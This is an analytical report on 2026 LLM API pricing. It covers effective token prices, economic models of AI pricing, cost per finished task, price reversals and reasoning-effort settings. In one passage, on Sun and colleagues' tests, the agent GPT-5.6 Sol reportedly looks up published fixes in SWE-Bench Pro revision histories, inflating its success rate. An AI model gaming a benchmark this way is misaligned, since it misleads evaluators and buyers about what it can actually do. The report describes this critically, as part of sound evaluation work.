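A cut in list prices lowers a customer's effective price only if the customer uses the models whose prices fell. The effective price can also fall without any cut if the customer shifts tokens to cheaper models. Suppose large models cost $1.20 per million tokens on average and small ones $0.20. A company that sends 53% of its tokens to large models pays an average of $0.73 per million tokens. If it reduces that share to 45%, it pays $0.65, or 11% less.

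Vercel publishes monthly totals for its gateway and values every request at the AI company's list price. The May figures come from its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and the June figures from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

| Change from the month before | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | +20% | +43% | Almost +20% |
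| June 2026 | +29% | +27% | Flat |
| July 2026 | +59% | +37% | −13.6% |

The average price of an OpenAI token fell 42% from June to July because 85% of OpenAI's additional volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. Price cuts had almost no effect, because Luna's came on July 30. With June's mix of models, the average price would have stayed about the same.

The average also hides differences between customers. A quarter of the teams Vercel studied lowered their cost per token by more than 30%, and another quarter paid at least 20% more per token. The teams that saved had mostly started with expensive models, and those that paid more had mostly started with cheap ones.

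Multiplying the monthly changes shows that spending and the number of tokens both grew about 2.5-fold between April and July, so the average price was about the same in both months. Vercel's October report, which Woolf cites, gives the price as 43.3% of its April level, with total spending still rising. Most of that fall must have happened after July, when the companies made their largest cuts. If spending was at least as high as in July, customers were using at least about 5.8 times as many tokens as in April (2.5 / 0.433). Some of this growth comes from new customers joining the gateway, so it does not show how much more each existing customer bought.

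Ramp's data show a similar fall in the effective price that American businesses paid, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September (Roytburg 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). These figures predate GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5. From 1 August, OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% to 48 cents, and Anthropic's by 22% to 90 cents. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, attributes the decline to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper models. The share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

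Bills for Ramp's biggest spenders fell along with prices. The top 1% of companies, which account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, spent nearly 10% less per employee in August than in July. Kharazian says companies now set cheaper models as the default for their staff. Amazon and Meta had already dropped their internal rankings of employees by token use in May. By contrast, total spending on Vercel's gateway rose over the summer.

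Anthropic's customers kept paying more per token than other companies' customers. In July the company received 65% of the spending on Vercel's gateway for 30% of the tokens, and its average price was 4.4 times the average for all other companies combined. Kharazian takes this as a sign that Anthropic has some power to charge more than its rivals, but says this power is shrinking as OpenAI gains share with lower prices.

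### The decline since 2020

Prices had been falling for years before these cuts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collects 62 list prices for well-known models from 2020 to early 2026. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold difference. Although this compares the top model of 2020 with a cheap model of 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash is much more capable than GPT-3, so the price of a given level of ability fell even further.

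To measure how steady the decline was, Du sorted models into three groups by input price and fitted a curve to each:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt), with a half-life of ln 2 / λ

Here P₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life is the time the price takes to halve. R² measures how closely the prices follow the curve, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly).

| Group | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | R² |
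|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 0.192 |
| Mid-tier | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 0.307 |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 0.031 |

The flagship curve explains almost none of the variation in flagship prices, so its half-life means little. New top models have often launched at higher prices than their predecessors. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024. DeepSeek's R1 launched a few months later at $0.55. Du argues from that difference that o1's price reflected market power more than cost.

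Even the fits for the cheaper groups are loose, and grouping models by price distorts the results. A model whose price drops below $5 leaves the flagship group, so the flagship curve does not show the fall. Under Du's rule, Luna's July cut would have moved it from the mid-tier to the economy group, and neither curve would show the 80% reduction. Du also applies the rule inconsistently, since the mid-tier example begins with GPT-4 at $30. The curves use only the price of fresh input, so they leave out the cheaper cache reads that agents mostly pay for.

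According to Du, prices began falling faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market with a very low price and OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The statistical test for this date looks stronger than it is, because Du tried every possible date and reported the one with the highest score. Du also attributes the long-run decline almost entirely to better software and model design rather than cheaper chips, but that estimate is a residual, the part of the decline that the measured factors don't explain. Du has data on the prices sellers charged but not on what they spent to run the models, so any reduction in profit margins would probably be counted as better technology.

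Prices fell much faster in the 2026 cuts than on Du's curves. At the economy half-life, Luna's input price would have taken 3.7 years to fall from $1 to $0.10, but it took 88 days. Sol's input price fell from $5 to $2 in the same 88 days, which would have taken two years at the mid-tier rate. Prices move in steps, so the decline will always look fast over a short period that includes several cuts. Vercel's average price had risen by almost 20% as recently as May. The cheapest models again had the largest cuts. Luna's input price fell by 90% and Sol's by 60%, while the top models, Astra and Fable, became 20% cheaper.

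Before these cuts, the prices customers paid fell more slowly than list prices for comparable models, and took 27 months to halve on OpenRouter. Customers who move to each better model as it comes out give up much of the saving they would get by staying with the old one.

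## What economic models say about these prices

Outsiders can see a seller's prices but not its cost of serving a request, so they can rarely tell from a price list why the seller chose a price. Economic theorists instead assume certain costs and customers and calculate which prices would earn the seller the most. These prices can then be compared with real price lists. Four recent papers take this approach to generative AI, covering sellers that compete for the same tasks, customers who value accuracy differently, customers who differ in patience, and the amount of reasoning a seller sets by default.

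### A user who retries until the answer is good

Mahmood (2024), in *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI*, starts with a user who keeps sending prompts until the answer is satisfactory. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability V, whatever happened before. The user always sends one prompt and, with probability 1 − V, is then back at the start. The expected number of prompts N therefore satisfies

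N = 1 + (1 − V) × N, which gives N = 1 / V.

If each prompt costs p and succeeds with probability V, a finished task costs p / V on average. An AI model that charges 4 cents and succeeds 80% of the time costs 5 cents per finished task, while one that charges 2 cents and succeeds 30% of the time costs 6.7 cents. The user picks the model with the lower ratio, so a model that succeeds twice as often can charge up to twice as much. The same formula applies to doing the job by hand, if p is the value of an hour's labour and V is the chance of finishing within the hour.

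The rule leaves out the user's time. If the time spent checking each answer is worth 10 cents, the two models cost 17.5 and 40 cents per finished task, and the gap grows from 1.7 to 22.5 cents. The provider of a strong model can then charge much more than the model's success rate alone would justify. The rule also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. If a model cannot do the task at all, retrying raises the cost without completing the task.

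### When a later seller takes every task

Mahmood then models a market with two sellers. Seller A sets its price, and seller B sees it before setting its own. Each seller charges a single price per prompt, whatever the task.

Suppose A charges 1 cent. Its model succeeds on 40% of programming prompts and 50% of summaries, while B's model succeeds on 80% of both. By the user's rule, B wins the programmers at any price up to 2 cents (1 × 80/40) and the people who want summaries at any price up to 1.6 cents (1 × 80/50). If there are 60 programming prompts and 40 prompts for summaries, B can choose between

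- 2 cents, winning only programming: 60 × 2 = 120 cents
- 1.6 cents, winning both: 100 × 1.6 = 160 cents

B charges 1.6 cents and A earns nothing. A would still earn nothing if it cut its price, because both of B's limits would fall in the same proportion.

In general, let κ₁ be B's success rate divided by A's on the task where B's advantage is larger, and κ₂ the same ratio on the other task. B takes both tasks, whatever A charges, when

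κ₂ / κ₁ > the first task's share of demand.

Here the ratio is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8, compared with a share of 0.6. Mahmood proves the result for demand that falls by a fixed percentage with each extra cent. With such demand, B's lower price is even more attractive because it also brings in more users.

A stays in the market if its model is nearly as good as B's on one task. Suppose A's model also succeeded on 80% of summaries. To win them, B would have to match A's price of 1 cent. It would then earn 100 cents from both tasks, less than the 120 cents from programming alone, so it would leave the summaries to A. A's price would still be limited, because as it rises, B's price for programming alone becomes high enough to deter programmers, and B does better by charging less and winning both tasks. With these success rates, if the best price without a rival were 10 cents, Mahmood's formula limits A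 to about 1.8 cents.

The result assumes that sellers and users all know how well each model does each task, and that sellers set their prices once and have no serving costs. Hosts of the same open-weight model on OpenRouter come closest to these assumptions. Their models should succeed equally often on every task, so a newcomer can undercut an existing host on all of them. But a host with a 10% lower price sold only about 12% more tokens, whereas in the theory it would win every user. Hosts also run the same model with different accuracy, which buyers cannot tell from the price.

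Plans that charged by the prompt, such as Copilot's premium requests, used the same pricing unit as Mahmood's model. For a user who had to buy extra requests, a multiplier of 2 was worth paying if the AI model succeeded twice as often as one with a multiplier of 1. Mahmood shows that the results also hold for prices per token, but the user then also has to know how many tokens an attempt will take. The competition between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 does not fit Mahmood's model, because a seller that lost customers to a cheaper rival could cut its own price within weeks.

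### Reducing each customer to one number

Customers also use the same model for very different purposes. A law firm may ask a few questions where a wrong answer is expensive, while an online shop may ask many where a mistake matters little. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, study a single seller that cannot tell these customers apart and offers them all the same menu of token packages.

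In their main case, a customer's benefit from a task is

w × xᵅ × yᵝ

where x and y are the input and output tokens spent on it, w is what accuracy on that task is worth to the customer, and α and β set how quickly extra tokens stop helping. If both are 1/4, using four times as many of each kind of token doubles the benefit. A further factor covers fine-tuning, which is extra training on the customer's own data and improves every task at once.

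Customers divide their tokens so as to get the most from them, which means giving more to the tasks with a high w. Once they have done so, the total benefit of a package equals its quality multiplied by a single number, θ. With α and β at 1/4,

θ = √(average of w² over all tasks).

Suppose accuracy is worth 1 to the law firm on a quarter of the possible tasks and nothing on the rest, while it is worth 0.5 to the shop on every task. Both customers have θ = √0.25 = 0.5. They value every package equally and choose the same one, so the seller only has to sort customers by θ.

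This simplification depends on all tasks using tokens in the same proportions. If the law firm mostly needed input tokens to read contracts and the shop mostly needed output tokens to write product descriptions, they could have the same θ and still want different packages.

### The menu that earns the most

The seller would like customers with a high θ to pay more, but they can always buy a small package instead. It therefore makes the small packages smaller than light users would like, so that heavy users do not want them. For each θ, the seller adds quality until

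θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ) = the cost of a little more quality

where F(θ) is the share of customers below θ and f(θ) is how densely customers cluster around θ. The subtracted term is the price of making a small package better. Everyone with a higher θ is then more tempted by it, and the seller has to charge all of them less.

The seller can offer this menu as a set of plans, each with an upfront fee and a price per token. The table applies the formulas to the paper's worked example, in which each token costs the seller 0.125 units of money and customers' θ lies between 0 and 1.

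| θ | Seller's cost | Upfront fee | Token price as a multiple of cost | Total payment | Payment as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 3.3 |
| 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 5.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 6.58 | 1.1 |

In this example, the 56% of customers with θ below 1/3 buy nothing, and a customer with θ of 0.5 buys a quarter of the tokens they would buy if tokens were priced at cost. The abstract describes higher markups for more intensive users, but under the paper's formulas the heaviest users pay the largest fee and the lowest markup per token. This holds for many common distributions of customers.

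In the example, a seller that lets customers choose how many tokens go to each task earns only about 10% less profit than one that dictates the allocation. This helps explain why companies sell tokens for general use instead of setting a price for each kind of work.

The later version of the paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), has the same structure with a simpler contract. The customer pays for a budget and spends it on tokens priced at the seller's cost. In the table, the customer with θ of 0.5 would pay 0.21 for tokens that cost 0.06. In slides for a talk, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin add that no other contract would earn the seller more if a customer's θ gives no information about which tasks that customer values most.

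### Which price lists resemble the menu

Subscriptions with included usage fit the theory best. In August 2026, GitHub Copilot's individual plans included $1.50 of credits per dollar on the $10 plan, $1.79 on the $39 plan and $2 on the $100 plan. Heavier users therefore paid less per token, although Copilot values credits at list prices rather than at cost.

Public API prices fit the theory less well. OpenAI and Anthropic charge no upfront fee, and their standard rate per token is the same for a thousand tokens as for a billion. Bergemann and colleagues expect that privately negotiated contracts include volume discounts, but outsiders cannot check this. They also compare their menu with OpenAI's prices in January 2025, when a fine-tuned model cost more per token than the ordinary version. In their theory, though, heavy users are the ones who fine-tune, and they pay a larger fee and less per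 token.

In the theory, the markup is also the same for every kind of token within a plan, so the ratio of output to input prices should equal the ratio of their costs. OpenAI's price ratio has changed too much from model to model for this to be likely.

The result depends on the assumption of a single seller. In the talk, Bergemann and colleagues relax it by adding rivals that sell an open-weight model at cost. The open model is cheaper to run but gains nothing from fine-tuning. Customers with a low θ use only the open model. Those with a middling θ buy from the leading company, which has to sell them enough tokens that adding open-model tokens is not worthwhile. Those with a high θ get the same package as they would without the rivals. OpenRouter's figures look similar, since open-weight models handle almost half of the tokens but receive a much smaller share of the money. But in the theory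 each customer uses only one kind of model, while many real customers probably use both.

### Customers who cannot wait

McDougall and Sankaralingam add impatience to this approach. In their theory, a task's value also depends on how much time is left before the customer's deadline when the answer arrives:

w × xᵅ × yᵝ × (time left)^γ

A customer with a high γ is impatient. Suppose the deadline is 10 seconds, and an answer takes 6 seconds on a cheap GPU and 1 second on a fast one, leaving 4 or 9 seconds to spare. The faster answer is worth 8% more to a customer with a γ of 0.1 and 38% more to one with a γ of 0.4. If those increases come to 2 cents and 9 cents, the seller can set the extra charge for the faster answer anywhere between the two. The impatient customer will pay it and the patient one will decline, so the seller doesn't need to know beforehand which customers are impatient.

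The hardware widens the gap because fast GPUs have their biggest lead when they serve few requests at once, and impatient customers need small batches. In the paper's illustration, the better chip is 1.5 times as fast with one request and 1.2 times as fast with 64. Impatient customers gained more from the faster chip in 87 of the 105 sets of assumptions that McDougall and Sankaralingam tested. In most of the exceptions, customers valued answers so little that hardware costs left hardly anything to gain from speed.

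In the theory, the best price per task does not depend on how many tasks a customer has. Response time depends on the length of each task and the batch it runs in, so serving 1,000 tasks costs 1,000 times as much as serving one. The seller saves nothing on a large order and has no reason to discount it. This result also requires that big customers value each task no more or less than small ones do, since otherwise the seller could use volume to estimate that value. Finally, each customer must have enough tasks to fill a batch, because the theory does not mix customers in one batch. Real sellers do mix them, so this last assumption is less of a problem in practice.

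McDougall and Sankaralingam report that offering two tiers yields 26% to 66% more profit than the better of two single tiers. They used Llama 3 70B on eight H100 GPUs at $18.32 an hour and on eight B200s at $30.32 an hour. They measure profit in their own units.

| Longest acceptable wait | Best single tier | Two tiers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4,978 (H100) | 3,986 | −20% |
| 30 seconds | 5,540 (B200) | 6,986 | +26% |
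| 50 seconds | 6,521 (B200) | 8,922 | +37% |
| 80 seconds | 7,503 (B200) | 11,427 | +52% |
| 100 seconds | 7,729 (B200) | 12,817 | +66% |

The headline range leaves out the 10-second case, in which a seller would do better with H100s alone. The gains also depend on hardware costs being large relative to the value of a request. When McDougall and Sankaralingam made requests ten times as valuable, two tiers lost money at most time limits and never gained more than 1.5%, because serving almost everyone on the faster chip was then more profitable.

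OpenAI's service tiers fit the sorting argument, since customers choose their own speed and price. The uniform token rates on most API lists fit the result on volume, but Cursor's $200 plan of 2025, which offered 20 times the usage of its $20 plan, does not. The theory assumes one seller, though McDougall and Sankaralingam argue that competition would lower the prices without changing the structure of the menu. A bigger gap is that it leaves out queues and busy hours. It covers waits of seconds, so it explains little about an eight-hour background tier, and explaining DeepSeek's daytime surcharge requires the separate argument for peak-load pricing.

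### When the default amount of reasoning matters

Customers can often adjust how much a model reasons, but the seller sets the default. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, study a seller that sets both a price per token and a default number of reasoning tokens. The user can keep the default, choose another number or leave.

Their formula for the chance of a correct answer after r reasoning tokens is

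D + A × (1 − e^(−br))

where D is accuracy without reasoning, A is the most that reasoning can add and b sets how quickly the improvement comes. They fitted it to two small open-weight models on five sets of maths and science questions. For Qwen3-8B on problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, 10,000 reasoning tokens bring accuracy from zero to about 50%.

A user who chooses freely keeps adding tokens until the next one is worth no more than it costs:

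v × A × b × e^(−br) = p + k

Here v is the value of a correct answer, p is the price of a token, and k is the cost of waiting for that token. If even the first token is worth less than p + k, the user wants no reasoning.

The default number of reasoning tokens changes how many tokens users choose only if they value not having to decide. Otherwise, they override any default that differs from their own choice. Users who value the convenience accept any default as long as the convenience is worth at least as much to them as what they lose by not choosing for themselves. The seller then sets the highest default they will accept if each reasoning token earns a profit, and may set the lowest if each one loses money.

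In one of the paper's AIME examples, a correct answer is worth 250 units of money to the user and convenience is worth 5. Under the formulas, at the seller's best price, the user would choose about 1,800 reasoning tokens but accept a default of up to about 4,200. The extra tokens raise the chance of a correct answer from 13% to 28%, which is worth about 36 units, but they add about 30 in charges and a delay valued at about 11. The user ends up 5 units worse off, which equals the value of convenience, and the seller sells more than twice as many reasoning tokens. Gundogan and colleagues measured the accuracy and speed but chose the values of 250 and 5, so the example shows how the effect works and not how large it is in practice.

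GitHub raised the default effort for Copilot's code reviews after customers began paying for the reasoning, which fits this account. But the result assumes one seller and one typical user whose preferences the seller knows. With many kinds of user, a default that suits a hard maths problem is wasteful for a simple question. If there were a rival seller, users would also have a better option than going without. The theory also assumes the model uses exactly the chosen number of reasoning tokens, but real effort settings control the length only loosely.

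### Quoting a price before the length is known

*Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) drops the assumption that the seller knows how long an answer will be when it makes an offer. Each offer therefore combines an AI model, a cap on tokens and a price.

Suppose a seller can generate 100,000 tokens in the next minute and each request has a cap of 25,000. If the seller reserves the full cap for each request, it can accept four. If those requests use 5,000 tokens each on average, 80% of the capacity goes unused. A seller that planned for the average could accept 20 requests but would run short if several turned out long. Accepting too many long requests early can also leave no room for later customers who would pay more. Predicting length helps, but a new version of the AI model can change both the length of its answers and the number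 of customers who accept an offer, so the seller has to keep updating its estimates.

OpenAI lets customers cap their output but charges only for the tokens the model generates. A customer with a cap of 25,000 tokens pays the same as one with a cap of 5,000 if their answers are equally long. But the higher cap leaves OpenAI less certain how much capacity the request will need. A discount for low caps would give customers a reason to say in advance how long an answer they need.

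## What a finished task costs

A price list gives the cost of a token, but buyers need correct answers and working programs. What those cost also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails, because sellers charge for failed attempts too:

cost per finished task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / success rate

Under Mahmood's retry rule, the cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose a model is priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An attempt that uses 2,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens, including reasoning, costs 6.4 cents. If 80% of attempts succeed, a finished task costs 6.4 / 0.8 = 8 cents. Another model is priced twice as high per token, but it uses only 2,000 output tokens for the same input and succeeds 95% of the time, so a finished task costs 4.8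 / 0.95 = 5.1 cents.

### When the cheaper model costs more

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on 12 tasks and compared what each pair of models cost on each task. In 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price (the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens) cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but running all the tasks on it cost 38% more.

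The first version of the paper, from March 2026, covers nine tasks with 11,872 questions in maths, science, programming and general knowledge. It found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 22%. These are its costs, including those for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects:

| Model | List price, input plus output | Cost of all nine tasks | Cost of MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | $1.50 | $23 | $4.84 |
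| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $53 | $7.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 | $219.47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $290 | $44.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $37 | $7.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 | $110.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 | $35.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 | $74.01 |

In the worst case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, despite its lower list price. But Chen and colleagues ran Haiku without reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash always reasons. The largest reversal between two models that both reason was on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $366.68, 8.9 times as much as Opus 4.6 at $41.23, although Gemini's list price was less than half of Opus's.

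The share of reversals depends heavily on which models are in the test. By the paper's cost figures, 25 of the 55 reversals involve Haiku. Another 16 come from two pairs with similar list prices, Gemini 3 Flash with Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2, where a buyer would not expect to save much. The other 14 are between reasoning models with clearly different list prices, and they make up about 8% of such comparisons. Buyers can therefore trust a large difference in list price more often than the overall share of reversals suggests, though they will sometimes be badly wrong.

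Most reversals come from reasoning tokens. Chen and colleagues give the example of a lottery question from the maths competition AIME, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered correctly. Their visible explanations were about equally long, but GPT-5.2 generated 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 11,749. GPT-5.2 charges $14 per million output tokens and Gemini $3, yet the output cost 1.4 cents on GPT-5.2 and 3.7 cents on Gemini. When Chen and colleagues left reasoning tokens out of every bill, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

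The later version of the paper adds agent tasks, where the cost also depends on the number of steps. One model may take ten times as many steps as another on the same task, and each step resends the history.

The cost also varies when the same model repeats the same task. Chen and colleagues ran 60 AIME questions six times each on three models. On average, the run with the most reasoning tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest, and in the most extreme case 9.7 times as many. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that agents' runs of the same programming task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens. A buyer who tries two models once each on one task therefore learns little about which is cheaper.

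### What a correct answer costs

Chen and colleagues added up the cost of all answers, right or wrong. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) divided the cost by the number of correct answers and tested what changes when a buyer sets the effort level.

Moon treats each request as a contract whose terms include the model, the effort setting, the limit on output, the price and the date. On 18 July 2026, Moon sent each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems to Claude Sonnet 5 ten times, five with effort set to high and five with no effort setting. Moon also sent each problem once to GPT-5.6 Terra and once to Claude Fable 5, with no effort setting. Moon fixed the prompts, the scoring and the statistical plan before looking at the results.

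| Model and effort | Correct answers | Cost per request | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no setting (default: medium) | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no setting (default: high) | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, set to high | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 8.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5, no setting (default: high) | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

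Setting Sonnet's effort to high added 1.03 cents per request (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents) and raised the cost per correct answer by 13%. It produced two more correct answers out of 150, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Anthropic's documentation gives high as Sonnet 5's default effort level, so both sets of requests should have had the same effort, and these results don't show what happens when a buyer raises it. The median request cost almost the same in both, 4.2 and 4.1 cents, and most of the difference came from the most expensive requests. With only 30 problems, a few very long answers can move the average, so the extra cent may be chance. It may also reflect an undocumented difference between the default and an explicit "high". In a much smaller test, Moon compared low and high effort on GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved four of five problems at both levels, but the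 cost per request rose from 1.0 cents at low effort to 4.1 cents at high.

Moon's figures also include a price reversal. In mid-July, Terra cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Sonnet 5 cost $2 and $10, yet a correct answer cost a third as much on Terra. Part of the gap probably comes from the default reasoning effort, which is medium for Terra and high for Sonnet 5.

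Fable 5 was the only model to solve all 30 problems, but each correct answer cost almost nine times as much as on Terra. The full set cost $6.47 on Fable and $0.70 on Terra, which solved 28, so Fable's two additional correct answers cost $2.89 each. A buyer who could recognise Terra's two wrong answers would spend less by sending only those problems to Fable.

### Starting with low effort

Effort settings offer the same opportunity within a single model. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort levels on maths, science, command-line work and software repair. Most of the researchers work for Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models.

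On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where more reasoning could not improve the result, the highest level still cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair software, the average cost of such a task on GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The agent also took more steps at higher effort, 28.4 instead of 14.7, which raised the input charge from $0.17 to $0.60.

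Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 steps per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and its tasks cost 4.6 times as much.

A model usually solves more tasks at higher effort, but it may fail some that it solved at lower effort. When Sun and colleagues raised Sol's effort from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, the model solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each agent task only once per level, so chance may explain much of the change.

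Some of the gain from higher effort also came from looking up answers. The software in SWE-Bench Pro comes with its revision history, which can contain the published fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A company whose bugs nobody has fixed yet should expect results closer to 59.1%.

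Reasoning effort is an example of what economists call a credence good, a service that the buyer cannot tell was needed even after receiving it. A car owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the mechanic needed to replace the gearbox. Likewise, a customer who gets a correct answer at high effort does not know whether low effort would have been enough.

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only when a check shows the first answer was wrong. Compared with always using the highest effort, the median saving across models was 25% on AIME, 42% on the science questions and 16% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17%. Four of the eight models, including Luna, also solved more tasks but cost more.

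This comparison somewhat favours the retry method, which allows a second attempt at each task it fails, while the fixed setting allows only one. Retrying also requires a reliable check, such as a test that the repaired program must pass. A lawyer who asks for a contract summary has no such test, and checking the summary by hand may cost more than the tokens.

The savings look larger when the customer's waiting time is included. Sun and colleagues priced it at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80% of the resulting cost, and the retry method's saving rose from 4.8% to 19.5%. The smaller figure is more relevant to someone who leaves an agent running overnight, because they do not lose that time.

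The kind of task also affects whether more reasoning is worth the extra tokens. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) collected 151 results for 27 model configurations. All three work for Lenovo, which sells hardware that companies would use to run models themselves. They found that reasoning helped most on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as maths and programming. It helped little with recalling facts, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't work it out. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from high to extra high improved the score by 0.3 points, less than one question. By their efficiency figures, the extra-high setting used about 1.7 times as many tokens.

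### How far price tracks performance

Models with a higher price per token perform better on average. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models to list everything they knew about 500 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia. They scored each model on how many of its statements the reference texts supported and how many of the reference facts it mentioned. The scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the price of output tokens, so price accounts for about half of the variation in scores (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

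Part of the link probably comes from size, since large models contain more knowledge and cost more to serve. Among the ten open-weight models, whose sizes are public, the score correlated at 0.81 with the logarithm of the number of weights.

The other half of the variation includes some large exceptions:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.17 | 0.279 |
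| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.42 | 0.340 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.00 | 0.311 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.00 | 0.452 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 | 0.213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25.00 | 0.374 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 20 models at an eighth of Opus 4.6's price. But its long reasoning made it expensive in Chen and colleagues' tests, and a correlation with the price per token does not show what each answer cost. The test also measures only factual knowledge. Giordano and Razniewski found that more effort barely changed the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but raised Opus 4.6's from 0.286 to 0.438.

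Price is a weaker guide when a model has to operate software tools. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on requests such as looking up a share price and placing an order. The more expensive models were not consistently better, and some models with low list prices cost more because they wrote so much. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, then trained a small program to pick the cheapest model likely to handle each request correctly. It got 78.3% of requests right, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. Training it required running tens of thousands of requests on all eight models, which would be worthwhile only for a company with a very large number of similar requests.

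Open-weight models may lose part of their price advantage in the same way. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. If an open model costs a third as much per token, it stops being cheaper once it uses three times as many. Its success rate can also vary because some hosts run the same model less accurately than others.

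### OpenAI's claims for Luna

When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, it advertised the cost per task as well as the price per token. It said that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, and that it did better than Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower.

The price lists account for most of the second figure. Luna's new rates were 2% to 2.4% of Fable 5's, so a task that used the same number of tokens on both would cost about 98% less on Luna. For the saving to reach almost 99%, Luna would have to use about half as many tokens as Fable 5.

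None of the independent studies above compares Luna with Fable 5, but Moon's figures for Terra, a larger model in Luna's family, make the difference in tokens plausible. Terra's output price was 30% of Fable's, but its cost per request was 11%, so Fable used almost three times as many output tokens. But Fable solved all 30 maths problems and Terra missed two, so Moon's results don't support OpenAI's claim that the cheaper model did better work.

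Luna's cost per task also rises with effort. In Sun and colleagues' tests on SWE-Bench Pro, it rose 5.3-fold, counting only tasks that Luna solved at every effort level. Even if OpenAI's estimate was based on low effort, a customer using the highest setting would still pay over 90% less than for Fable 5. The claim about last year's models is harder to check because it depends on which models and tests OpenAI chose.

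### What the buyer cannot check

All these cost figures rely on token counts that the sellers report. Moon calculated the cost of the July requests from the reported counts, and it matched the change in the account balances to the cent. The sellers therefore charged for the tokens they reported, but a customer cannot confirm that the models generated that many.

The model's reasoning is the main obstacle to checking what a finished task costs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show at most a summary of it, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). If a usage record lists 2,624 reasoning tokens, the customer has no full text to check that number against.

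Customers cannot fully check the token count of visible text either, because different sequences of tokens can spell the same sentence and customers see only the sentence. Sellers can also raise the count openly by changing the tokenizer, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7.

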